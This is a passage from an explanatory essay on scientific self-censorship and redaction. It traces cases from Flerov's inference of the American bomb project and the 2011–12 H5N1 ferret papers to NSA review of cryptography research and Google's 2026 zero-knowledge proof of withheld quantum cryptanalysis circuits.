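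Fritz Houtermans, a physicist who worked under police supervision for a private firm in Germany, also thought of making plutonium in a reactor. According to notes in *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024), he relied on published work and did not know whether fission released enough neutrons for his scheme, which required more than two per fission. The papers of April 1939 could not have settled this, because Columbia had estimated about two and the French three to four.

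### What Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov had worked on fission under Kurchatov before the German invasion of 1941, when most Soviet physicists moved to war work and nuclear research stopped. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of the historian David Holloway's work on the Soviet bomb, Flerov wanted the research to resume but could not persuade his colleagues or the government. He then found that American journals were no longer printing new papers on nuclear physics, and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When he got no answer, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

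How much Flerov could learn from the missing fission papers depended on how likely they were to stop without an American bomb project. Suppose he initially thought such a project was 10 percent likely, and that if there was one, the papers would stop with a probability of 90 percent. If he saw a 30 percent chance that they would stop without a project, because physicists had gone into other war work, the silence should have raised his estimate from 10 percent to 25 percent. If he put that chance at only 5 percent, his estimate should have risen to 67 percent. Many American physicists really had gone to work on other weapons, so the evidence was weaker than Flerov may have thought. Ord doubts that the United States had any realistic way to avoid giving this clue.

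Ord dates the Soviet discovery to 1940, when the names of well-known physicists and chemists began to disappear from the journals, but 1942 fits the other evidence better. American physicists were still publishing on uranium in June 1940. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued for a Soviet uranium project on the strength of recent papers, most of them foreign. The names may have begun to disappear in 1940, with Flerov drawing his conclusion in 1942.

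It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. On 28 September 1942, the State Committee of Defence issued *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), which ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. According to a note in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Soviet scientists and intelligence reports had both prompted Stalin to act. Flerov was one of those scientists, but the spies had much better evidence.

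### Knowing that a bomb is possible

Ord considers the fact that a bomb was possible one of the most important secrets. In the early 1940s, no government could tell whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. A government that stopped halfway would lose all the money it had spent. Once it knew that somebody else had succeeded, it could spend heavily without fearing that loss. Flerov's guess was therefore worth sending to Stalin, even though Flerov had learned nothing about how the Americans would build their bomb.

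Soviet officials rejected a set of nuclear proposals before they knew a bomb was possible and approved it afterwards. In October 1940, Maslov and his colleague V. S. Shpinel applied for an inventor's certificate for a uranium bomb. With the physicist Fritz Lange, they also proposed centrifuges to separate the uranium-235. Khlopin (1941), in *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, reported that neither type of centrifuge could yet separate enough uranium for practical work. Another institute doubted that a nuclear explosion was possible at all. The defense ministry's inventions office turned the applications down, then approved them in December 1946.

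Shpinel (2002), defending his own invention in *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and L D Ryabev*, says the American bomb had removed the doubts. Goncharov and Ryabev, who wrote a history of the first Soviet bomb, think his design could not have worked and suggest that the office was probably honoring the first Soviet attempt at a bomb design. But if the design was no better in 1946 than in 1941, the officials probably changed their minds because they knew by then that uranium could explode.

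After Hiroshima, the Americans could protect only the details. Groves had commissioned Smyth's official account partly to set out what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a product of fission builds up, absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans had meant to leave this sentence out, and they removed it from the second version. Within a few months, Soviet readers had compared the versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them to the problem.

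## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011, a US advisory board asked two teams of virologists to redact their papers by publishing the conclusions but leaving out the details needed to repeat the work. The Americans had attempted something similar with Smyth's account of the atomic bomb. The teams and their journals disliked the request but agreed conditionally. Months later, the journals published both papers in full, with official permission.

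The papers concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and seldom spreads between them. By early 2012, doctors had confirmed about 600 human cases, and nearly 60 percent of those patients had died. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use in place of humans. Nobody knew whether either virus would spread between people.

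The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects. According to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*, a panel of experts advised NIH in 2006 to find out how bird flu might start spreading from person to person. One panel member recalled that the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, but that the danger of deliberate misuse "didn't really surface."

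### The request

Fouchier announced his result before anyone asked him to withhold it. He spoke at a flu conference in Malta on 12 September 2011, according to a reporter who was there, in Scientific American's *What Really Happened in Malta This September*. The next day, the conference newspaper quoted him as calling the result "very bad news, indeed," and roughly outlined what his team had done. Two science magazines carried the story later that month. Anyone who followed flu research could now learn that H5N1 was able to become airborne in mammals, so an agreement to withhold the research could keep only the details secret.

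Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both. Officials had set up this board of scientists, lawyers and security specialists after the 2001 anthrax attacks. It had reviewed a few papers, including two in 2005 on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, and had never advised against publishing a paper in full.

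On 12 October, eight members received the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined them, and over five and a half weeks the board exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November it recommended redaction. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and editors as a "non-binding" recommendation. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) includes the department's announcement of 20 December.

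The board explained its reasoning in *Science* in January. Governments needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals so that they could prepare for a pandemic, and they could learn this from the redacted papers. But the experimental details might help a person, organization or government make such a virus, and the board thought the possible harm was too great to justify printing them. All the members agreed. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had at first disliked the idea of redaction but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work.

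### A conditional yes

Neither the board nor the US government could forbid publication. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, points out in *Science versus Spin* (2012) that the editors were legally free to print the papers and that American law would have let the researchers post them online. But a scientist who did this after the government had persuaded a major journal not to print the paper would have risked their career. Fouchier and Kawaoka therefore had more to lose by refusing than Joliot did in 1939, when the request came from a physicist with no regular post.

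They criticized the recommendation in public but agreed to follow it (Cohen, 2012, *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*). The two journals also agreed in principle. According to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, they did so on the condition that the US government find a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

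This is *controlled access*, in which only vetted people who need the withheld details receive them. The journals wanted it because laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating might use the details to recognize a dangerous strain in samples from birds or patients. Redaction alone would have kept the details from these laboratories as well as from anyone planning an attack. The government said it was working on a system to provide this access.

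The agreement required less of its members than Szilard's had. Fouchier had already announced his discovery, and both teams would still have published their main conclusions under their own names, so they had little risk of losing credit for being first. The agreement also involved only two teams and two journals, and each knew who the others were.

### The research pause

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that for 60 days they would not try to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals or experiment with the H5N1 viruses that already did. NIH and other US agencies said they would observe the pause in their own laboratories and in work they funded.

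The researchers promised to stop experiments, not to withhold results. They wanted time for an international discussion, as biologists had when they paused some gene-splicing work in the 1970s. The pause also made the redaction agreement easier to keep, since a third laboratory that repeated the work would have had its own details to publish, but it could not stop a laboratory that had never joined.

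In February, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting extended the pause until authorities had settled the safety conditions for such work. A group of scientists ended it on 23 January 2013, according to a news story reproduced in Democracy Astray's *Mutant virus sparks bioethics debate* (2013). The pause had lasted a year and three days, about six times as long as planned, and had continued for seven months after the secrecy ended.

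### Why nobody built controlled access

The WHO held its meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The 22 participants, most of them flu researchers, read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers and that the full versions should be published after a delay to review safety and explain the research to the public.

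Their main objection was that no system for controlled access existed. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified for access, who would run the system and how to send the details securely to laboratories in many countries. They also doubted that so many readers could keep the details confidential. Some participants thought redaction would achieve little, because the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

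Casadevall had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. He thought that if the work was easy to repeat, journals should not print a recipe. His argument concerns less skilled readers, who might have needed the missing details, while the other concerns experienced flu virologists, who might have managed without them. The protection redaction offered therefore depended on how many people needed those details, and the WHO's report does not estimate that number.

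US officials also faced legal obstacles to sharing the withheld material. John Holdren, the White House science adviser, wrote to a congressman in April that the government had never needed a system for this before, because the board had never asked anyone to withhold part of a paper. *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (CIDRAP, 2012) quotes his letter on the "serious legal and procedural hurdles" to creating one in time. Export rules limited what the government could send abroad. Once a foreign official had a paper, that country's freedom-of-information law might also force its release.

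Controlled access was politically awkward too. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks supplied virus samples to laboratories abroad, and in 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO members had adopted an agreement to share samples and the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia saw an American plan to choose who could read the results as a way of withholding them.

A contributor to *The fight over flu* suggested giving the job to the WHO, which already had a committee to oversee research on the smallpox virus. International experts would approve the research and choose the readers, who would see the papers only on a screen. A database would record who had read them and what they did with the information. Leaks would have been easier to trace, but the plan would probably have needed new legal safeguards. In 2007, the board had urged the government to prepare for restricted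 publication, but little came of it because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures.

Gregory Breit's committee had managed controlled access in 1940 without any of this, but it had only a few readers to supply, most of them in one country. Flu surveillance involves far more people. If each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking a paper, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one of 60 readers will leak it, and with 500 readers a leak is almost certain. Even if vetting cut each reader's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of a leak among 500 readers would still be 39 percent.

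By the end of February, roughly 60 people outside the two teams had probably read the papers officially. That estimate includes the board's 22 voting members, its nonvoting members and advisers (about two dozen), and the people at the WHO meeting, a few of whom belonged to more than one group. It excludes the journals' editors and reviewers.

It is less clear how many others had seen the manuscripts. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Butler that many flu researchers already had, so restricting the papers would gain little. Ebright had no obvious reason to exaggerate in favor of publication, since he thought the experiments should never have received funding. Cohen wrote two weeks later that only "a select group" outside the teams had read drafts. Neither gave a number. Nobody seems to have made the manuscripts public.

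### What Fouchier's virus could do

While the manuscripts were confidential, many people believed that Fouchier's airborne virus killed the ferrets that caught it. *New Scientist* had reported this after the Malta talk, and ABC News repeated it in January. In November, Fouchier had called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make."

On 29 February, at a public meeting in Washington, he said that ferrets infected through the air did not die or even become severely ill. He also said the virus spread less efficiently than seasonal flu, although he had reportedly said in Malta that it spread just as efficiently.

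Fouchier said at a press conference that he had not felt free to discuss the details while the journal and the board were reviewing his paper (Yong, 2012, *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*). If so, confidentiality let a false rumor persist for months, because the people who could have corrected it felt obliged to stay silent. But confidentiality cannot explain the Malta talk, which came before the board's review. Sandman thinks Fouchier changed his account because he first wanted to attract interest in his study and later wanted to calm people down.

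The board's members had read the original manuscript, so the press reports should have mattered less to them. Fouchier said that some members had still misunderstood how lethal the virus was, because his first draft was not explicit enough. All seven members Cohen contacted after the Washington meeting said that the clarifications had not, at first sight, changed their views.

### The reversal

The government asked the board to review revised versions of both papers on 29 and 30 March. Its members first read them in silence for two hours. Fouchier and Kawaoka then presented their work, and the members reportedly questioned Fouchier for two hours. The board also received unpublished data on H5N1 in the wild and a classified security briefing.

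Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that the government could not set up controlled access quickly. This effectively ruled out redaction, so the board's members had to choose between publishing each paper in full and not publishing it at all. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's once some scientific points in it were clarified.

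The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. They disagreed mainly about Fouchier's paper.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the details? | Probably not, since the papers did not seem to describe a virus that was both airborne and highly lethal | Yes, since Fouchier's virus was airborne and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain |
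| Would the details help health officials? | They might improve monitoring of wild viruses and decisions about vaccines | Not soon, since natural viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring was too slow to catch an airborne strain before it spread |
| What about relations with other countries? | Withholding the details could damage cooperation against pandemics | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to come soon |

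The members still disagreed, partly over the factual question of how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. Ferrets infected through the air had survived, but ferrets are only a rough guide to people. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no data to convince him that the virus was any less virulent than its natural parent. According to Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, even the 12 who voted in favor were uneasy about this. They also advised that the paper should not include any further information that would let someone make a virus both airborne and highly lethal.

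The board may have reversed itself partly because redaction was no longer an option. In November, members who preferred full publication to none could vote for redaction alongside members who preferred the opposite. The board looked unanimous because nobody had to reveal a second choice until March, when every member did. New information and the revised wording also mattered. Keim suspected that the board would have voted against the papers if they had come back in their original form.

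### A complaint from inside the board

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. About ten days after the meeting, he wrote to NIH that officials had planned it in a way "designed to produce the outcome that occurred." The letter reached reporters at *Science* and *Nature* within days, but the manuscripts had by then stayed confidential for six months.

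CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) sets out Osterholm's objections. Osterholm directed CIDRAP, an infectious disease center, but Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* also reported his charge of bias. He wrote that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them, and that nobody who monitored H5N1 in the field had tested the claim that the details would help. He called the security briefing useless. He also wrote that Fouchier had told the board about a further result, not in the paper, that would raise all the same questions.

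Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that she had sent members the draft agenda a week earlier and that Osterholm had not commented on it. She added that two of the people present, from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO, had experience with H5N1 monitoring, and that many members had found the briefing helpful. CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) quotes her as writing that there was "no 'right answer'" that officials wanted.

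Patterson answered several of Osterholm's points about the agenda, but NIH still had a conflict of interest. It had funded both experiments, and it managed the board and funded many members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board who favored publishing both papers, admitted that the thought of offending NIH had crossed his mind, though he said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that paid for the experiments, called the idea of revenge "preposterous." NIH probably influenced the result more by telling members that controlled access was impossible than by choosing the speakers.

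The WHO meeting had a similar weakness, since most of its participants were flu researchers, who had a professional interest in reading and publishing such work. This left it open to the bias that Bostrom and colleagues see in votes limited to those able to publish.

### The Dutch licence

On 20 April, Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, according to Science News' *Designer Flu*.

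Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. On 7 March, the Dutch health minister had told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union would require an export permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). The rules exempted basic scientific research. Fouchier thought his paper qualified, but the economics ministry disagreed.

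In mid-April, Fouchier announced that he would send the paper to *Science* without an export permit. He reasoned that once the journal had it, the Dutch government could not stop an American publisher from printing it. An official said that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. Within about a week, he applied for a permit, though he still denied that he needed one. KFF Health News' *Dutch Government Rule Export Permit Required To Publish Controversial Bird Flu Study* quotes *Nature*'s report that he hoped this was an acceptable compromise. The government granted the permit on 27 April, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), and *Science* published the paper in the third week of June.

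Erasmus Medical Center then took the government to court over the principle. In September 2013 a judge sided with the government, and Fouchier said he was "stunned," according to DutchNews.nl's *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* explains that an appeal court later annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. The case therefore did not settle whether scientists need a permit to publish.

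If Fouchier had carried out his threat, he would have broken Dutch law, but he would not have been a defector in the ordinary sense. He had agreed to an American request for redaction, which the American board had since withdrawn. Because of Dutch law, the withholding was not purely voluntary in its last weeks, at least for him. Kawaoka faced no similar legal threat, and his team still kept to the agreement.

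### An agreement that nobody broke

The authors and journals kept the details out of print until the officials who had asked for redaction approved full publication. Nobody defected, and no outsider published the same work first. Counting from the board's advice in November 2011, the agreement delayed Kawaoka's paper by a little over five months and Fouchier's by seven.

If the majority was right about the danger, the outcome was reasonable. The researchers had time to explain their results better, the government wrote new rules, and health officials received the details after a modest delay. If the minority was right, two journals and two governments arranged the release of information that could help someone start a pandemic. Group decisions protect against one unusually optimistic scientist, but not against a mistaken majority. Nobody has shown that anyone misused the papers, but this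 is weak evidence either way, since the minority feared a rare disaster.

On either view, the agreement did not deliver what its members had asked for. The board wanted the details to reach health officials and nobody else, and in March both the majority and the minority still called for a way to do this. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would have preferred controlled access for these papers. The journals had made it a condition of redaction, and the government had started working on it without knowing whether it was possible. When the government could not arrange it, the journals no longer had a reason to withhold anything. Joliot's condition in 1939, that every relevant laboratory take part, was just as hard to meet, but he published without waiting.

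The request also came very late. By November 2011, the teams had finished the experiments, Fouchier had described his in public, and dozens of people were reading the papers. Relman said that nobody wanted to discuss such questions "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute." Ebright doubted that anyone could make an open result secret at that stage. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports his view that much of the information was already public and that the rest would probably have leaked.

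### Reviewing the research before it starts

The US government issued its first new rules on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting. Federal agencies now had to check whether the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins included any of seven kinds of experiment, among them those that made a pathogen spread more easily or infect new hosts. If safer methods could not reduce the risk enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop paying for it. NIH soon found that fewer than ten of its projects needed further attention.

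The policy influenced the March vote. Keim said his view of the two papers had always depended on what the next experiment would be, and that somebody would now be watching for it. But he and Ebright criticized the policy for letting agencies review their own projects without independent oversight. Later policies, in 2014, 2017 and 2024, gave research institutions more responsibility and added reviews of pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

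In May 2025, President Trump went further with Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. NIH carried out the order through notices that May and June, listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

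The permanent rules followed on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the four earlier policies and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers work on any pathogen, not just those on a list, if the work could seriously harm society. Making a virus more transmissible or changing which animals it infects can qualify, so a proposal like Fouchier's would probably no longer receive American money. A single independent body will review borderline proposals. Researchers who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose federal funding for up to five years.

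The 2025 suspension remains in force until that body exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance. The policy gave officials 90 days, until mid-October, to create the body, and it set deadlines of mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027 for the guidance. The policy does not yet cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, although the government is considering new legislation.

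Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of such experiments, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also mentions supporters of regulation who worry about the policy's vague wording. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories could stop research needed to counter future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

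The policy gives much less guidance on dangerous papers that already exist. Agencies can add terms to a grant that govern how information is shared, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual, but they still decide whether to publish.

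## Other restraints, kept and broken, in biology and cryptography

### The gene-splicing pause

The flu researchers who stopped their experiments in January 2012 were following a precedent. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, DNA joined together from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put genes from animal viruses, some of which cause tumors, into bacteria.

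Berg had already held back once on his own. In 1971 his laboratory was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, but he dropped the plan after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object. Hardly anyone else could have done the experiment then, so his decision was enough to prevent it. By 1974 one person's decision was no longer enough, because Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had published a much easier method. Both signed Berg's letter.

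The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. About 150 people came, most of them scientists. They agreed to end the seven-month pause for most of the work, with precautions matched to the risk, but to keep the most dangerous experiments on hold. In 1976 NIH turned the recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded.

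No one is known to have broken the pause. Berg later wrote that everybody had observed it, and there are good reasons to believe him, although he had reason to be proud of it and nobody was inspecting laboratories. A biologist who cheated would have gained nothing without publishing, and the paper would have revealed the breach. In 1939, publishing was itself the breach, and it brought credit at once. Biologists who waited also had no finished discovery to lose. Berg's group made its request in two of the most widely read scientific journals, so few people in the field could have missed it. Szilard could not have asked so openly without telling German physicists what to look for.

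Biologists were less careful once they were competing for a valuable result. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to copy the gene for insulin, and used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved carrier. *Science* reported the incident that September. By then there were written rules and a funder that could enforce them, neither of which had existed during the pause.

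The disasters that Berg's group feared did not happen, and NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979. The pause may therefore have prevented very little harm, but it also delayed little research, since it covered a small part of the field for well under a year.

### A toxin gene and a pox virus

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and his colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. Journals normally require authors to put a new gene's sequence in a public database. Arnon's team withheld the sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against the toxin, and planned to publish the sequence once there was a treatment. The team had consulted several government agencies, and the journal made an exception.

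This was redaction, as in the bird flu case, but only one team and one journal had to keep the secret. It lasted about fourteen months, until a group that included scientists from the Food and Drug Administration published the bacterium's genome, including the toxin gene, in December 2014. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also tested the toxin and found that it was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin would neutralize it.

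Nobody broke this agreement, and the main reason for it turned out to be mistaken. Arnon's team had been cautious, given the evidence it had. But the case supports what the British physicists told Szilard in 1935 about science without open criticism, because other specialists could not check the alarming claim properly until they had the bacterium or its sequence.

David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Evans told a WHO committee about it in late 2016, and newspapers had reported it by the following summer. Critics feared that someone would use the same method to recreate smallpox. *Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the team's paper, but *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee on research that could be misused decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

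The editors of the three journals had made no agreement with each other, and danger was not the only consideration. The editors of *Science* had said that the paper did not contain enough new biology to justify the work of a security review. Still, the result was what the unilateralist's curse predicts. If each journal has an 80 percent chance of rejecting a dangerous paper, an author who tries three of them has a 49 percent chance of getting it printed, and one who tries ten has an 89 percent chance. Breit avoided this in 1940 by having all the editors send their doubtful papers to the same committee.

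### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Cryptography is the study of making and breaking codes. In the United States it had long belonged mostly to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing on it, and Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the early conflicts that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its coming symposium might break the law on arms exports. The society held the symposium anyway, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. Then the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face up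 to two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

The American Council on Education set up a group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel, to find something better. The group rejected compulsory review because its members had no security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and because they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. They proposed that authors send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to accept the result.

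Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He thought nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied to working systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found only two that affected national security, both of which it settled to everyone's satisfaction. This was a small burden on a field that, by Wallerstein's count, had a few dozen researchers and published fewer than 100 papers a year. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 percent of papers. But these figures cover only the papers that authors chose to send, and authors who expected trouble had the most reason not to. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip past it. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law article, judged that the scheme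 had failed and called for legislation.

Like Breit's committee, the scheme reached authors early and had someone to judge the danger and a way to settle disputes. It was weaker because its judge, the NSA, had a stake in the answer. The agency wanted foreign governments to go on using codes it could break, and it could seldom say which ones those were, whereas Breit's reviewers were physicists who could explain a decision to an author in his own terms. Many cryptographers also thought that publishing good codes made people safer, so they did not see the harm they were supposed to be preventing.

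### The Merkle paper

In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox in California, wrote a paper on three fast encryption tools that ran as ordinary software, when most systems needed special equipment. Xerox showed it to government officials because it wanted a license to export a program. Xerox executives told John Markoff of *The New York Times* that the NSA had said it preferred that the paper not be published. The NSA told Markoff it had no record of reviewing the paper. Xerox held the paper back, and its vice president for research called this a business decision unrelated to pressure from the NSA.

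John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant, gave a different reason. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989), he wrote that the NSA, which bought a lot of equipment from a division of Xerox, had threatened to take its business elsewhere. Merkle had telephoned Gilmore that day, 13 July, to say that Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. Gilmore already had a copy and offered to sell copies to anyone for ten dollars each. He thought this made the paper a published work and so exempt from the export rules. About twenty minutes later he posted the paper itself on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. It went to more than 8,000 sites around the world, according to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989).

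Merkle had given the paper to several colleagues for comment, and one of them passed it to Gilmore out of concern that the NSA had restricted it. People usually call this a leak, but Gilmore maintained that Xerox had handed out copies without conditions for several months before the NSA heard of the paper. If he was right, the reviewer broke no confidence. Gilmore himself had made no promise to anyone. Merkle told the sites that had received the paper that he disagreed with Gilmore's actions. Gilmore could not be prosecuted, and Xerox decided not to sue.

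Nothing in the voluntary scheme could have stopped him. It gave Merkle a right of appeal, but his employer made the decision in this case. It also gave the NSA no leverage over a reader who sold the agency nothing. The secrecy ended the day Merkle told him about it. Xerox also seems to have lost interest in secrecy, since by November anyone could download the program for a revised version of Snefru, one of the three tools.

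### Claiming credit without telling

Merkle's colleagues had to see his paper to judge it, and one of them gave it away. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke claimed priority without showing anyone his work, by printing his law of springs as an anagram. He published the solution two years later, which proved that he had written the sentence by 1676. Until then, readers could not tell whether the law was true, or whether the anagram contained a law at all.

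A *zero-knowledge proof* deals with both problems. It lets someone convince other people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple example, Alice knows a secret number *s*. She has published *v*, the remainder when *s*² is divided by *N*, a very large number that nobody else can factor. She wants to convince Bob that she knows *s*.

She picks a random number *r* and sends Bob the remainder of *r*². Bob tosses a coin. If it comes up heads, she must send him *r*, and he checks that its square matches what she sent. If it comes up tails, she must send *r* × *s*, and he checks that its square matches *r*² × *v*. Someone who didn't know *s* could prepare an answer for heads or for tails but not for both, so Bob would catch them half the time. After 20 rounds with a new *r* each time, a bluffer has about one chance in a million of passing them all. Bob learns nothing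 about *s*, because he sees only random numbers, or *s* multiplied by a random number.

Alice can do without Bob by using a hash function, which turns any file into a short, unpredictable fingerprint. She can't control the fingerprint of her own messages, so she takes the coin tosses from it, and she adds more rounds so that she can't keep trying until she gets lucky. This produces a file that anyone can check at any time. If the file also includes a fingerprint of the secret, she can release the secret years later and show that it is the one she had when she posted the proof.

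Google used a proof of this kind in the spring of 2026. Its researchers had designed circuits, or sequences of operations, that a future quantum computer could use to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and much else. They estimated that the attack would take minutes on a machine with fewer than half a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. No such machine exists yet. Google had always published this sort of work in full, but this time it withheld the circuits. The researchers' reason was that "detailed cryptanalytic blueprints could be weaponized by adversarial actors," according to *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto*, by Succinct, the company that supplied the software for the proof. SecurityWeek reports that Google worked out the approach with the US government and offered it as a model for others.

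Bitcoin owners needed a reason to believe the estimate. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* points out that an unsupported claim about breaking a currency can itself damage the currency by frightening people. The proof let outsiders confirm that Google had circuits of the size it claimed.

A program could check a hidden circuit by running it on many random inputs and approving it if every answer is right. A circuit that was wrong on 1 percent of inputs would pass 1,000 such tests about once in 23,000 tries. The zero-knowledge proof then shows that the program ran and approved a circuit, without revealing the circuit.

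The proof depends on the checking program, and Google's had flaws. In April the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the firm had exploited bugs in Google's code and had made no discovery about quantum computing. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood, but for about two weeks someone could have used them to claim credit for circuits that did not exist.

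*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), an article on a trade site, reports that other researchers matched and improved on Google's circuits within two months. Its figure for the circuits' size is far below Google's own, so its details need some caution. If its main claim is right, nobody broke an agreement, since only Google had decided to withhold the circuits. The proof protected Google's credit, but rivals also learned from it that such circuits existed and how small they could be, much as Soviet officials learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

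The method would also have been of little use to Szilard. It works for claims that a computer can test, such as those about a circuit, a mathematical proof or a program. No computer can confirm from a file that uranium gave off two neutrons per fission in a laboratory at Columbia, or that a virus spread between ferrets.

### December 2026

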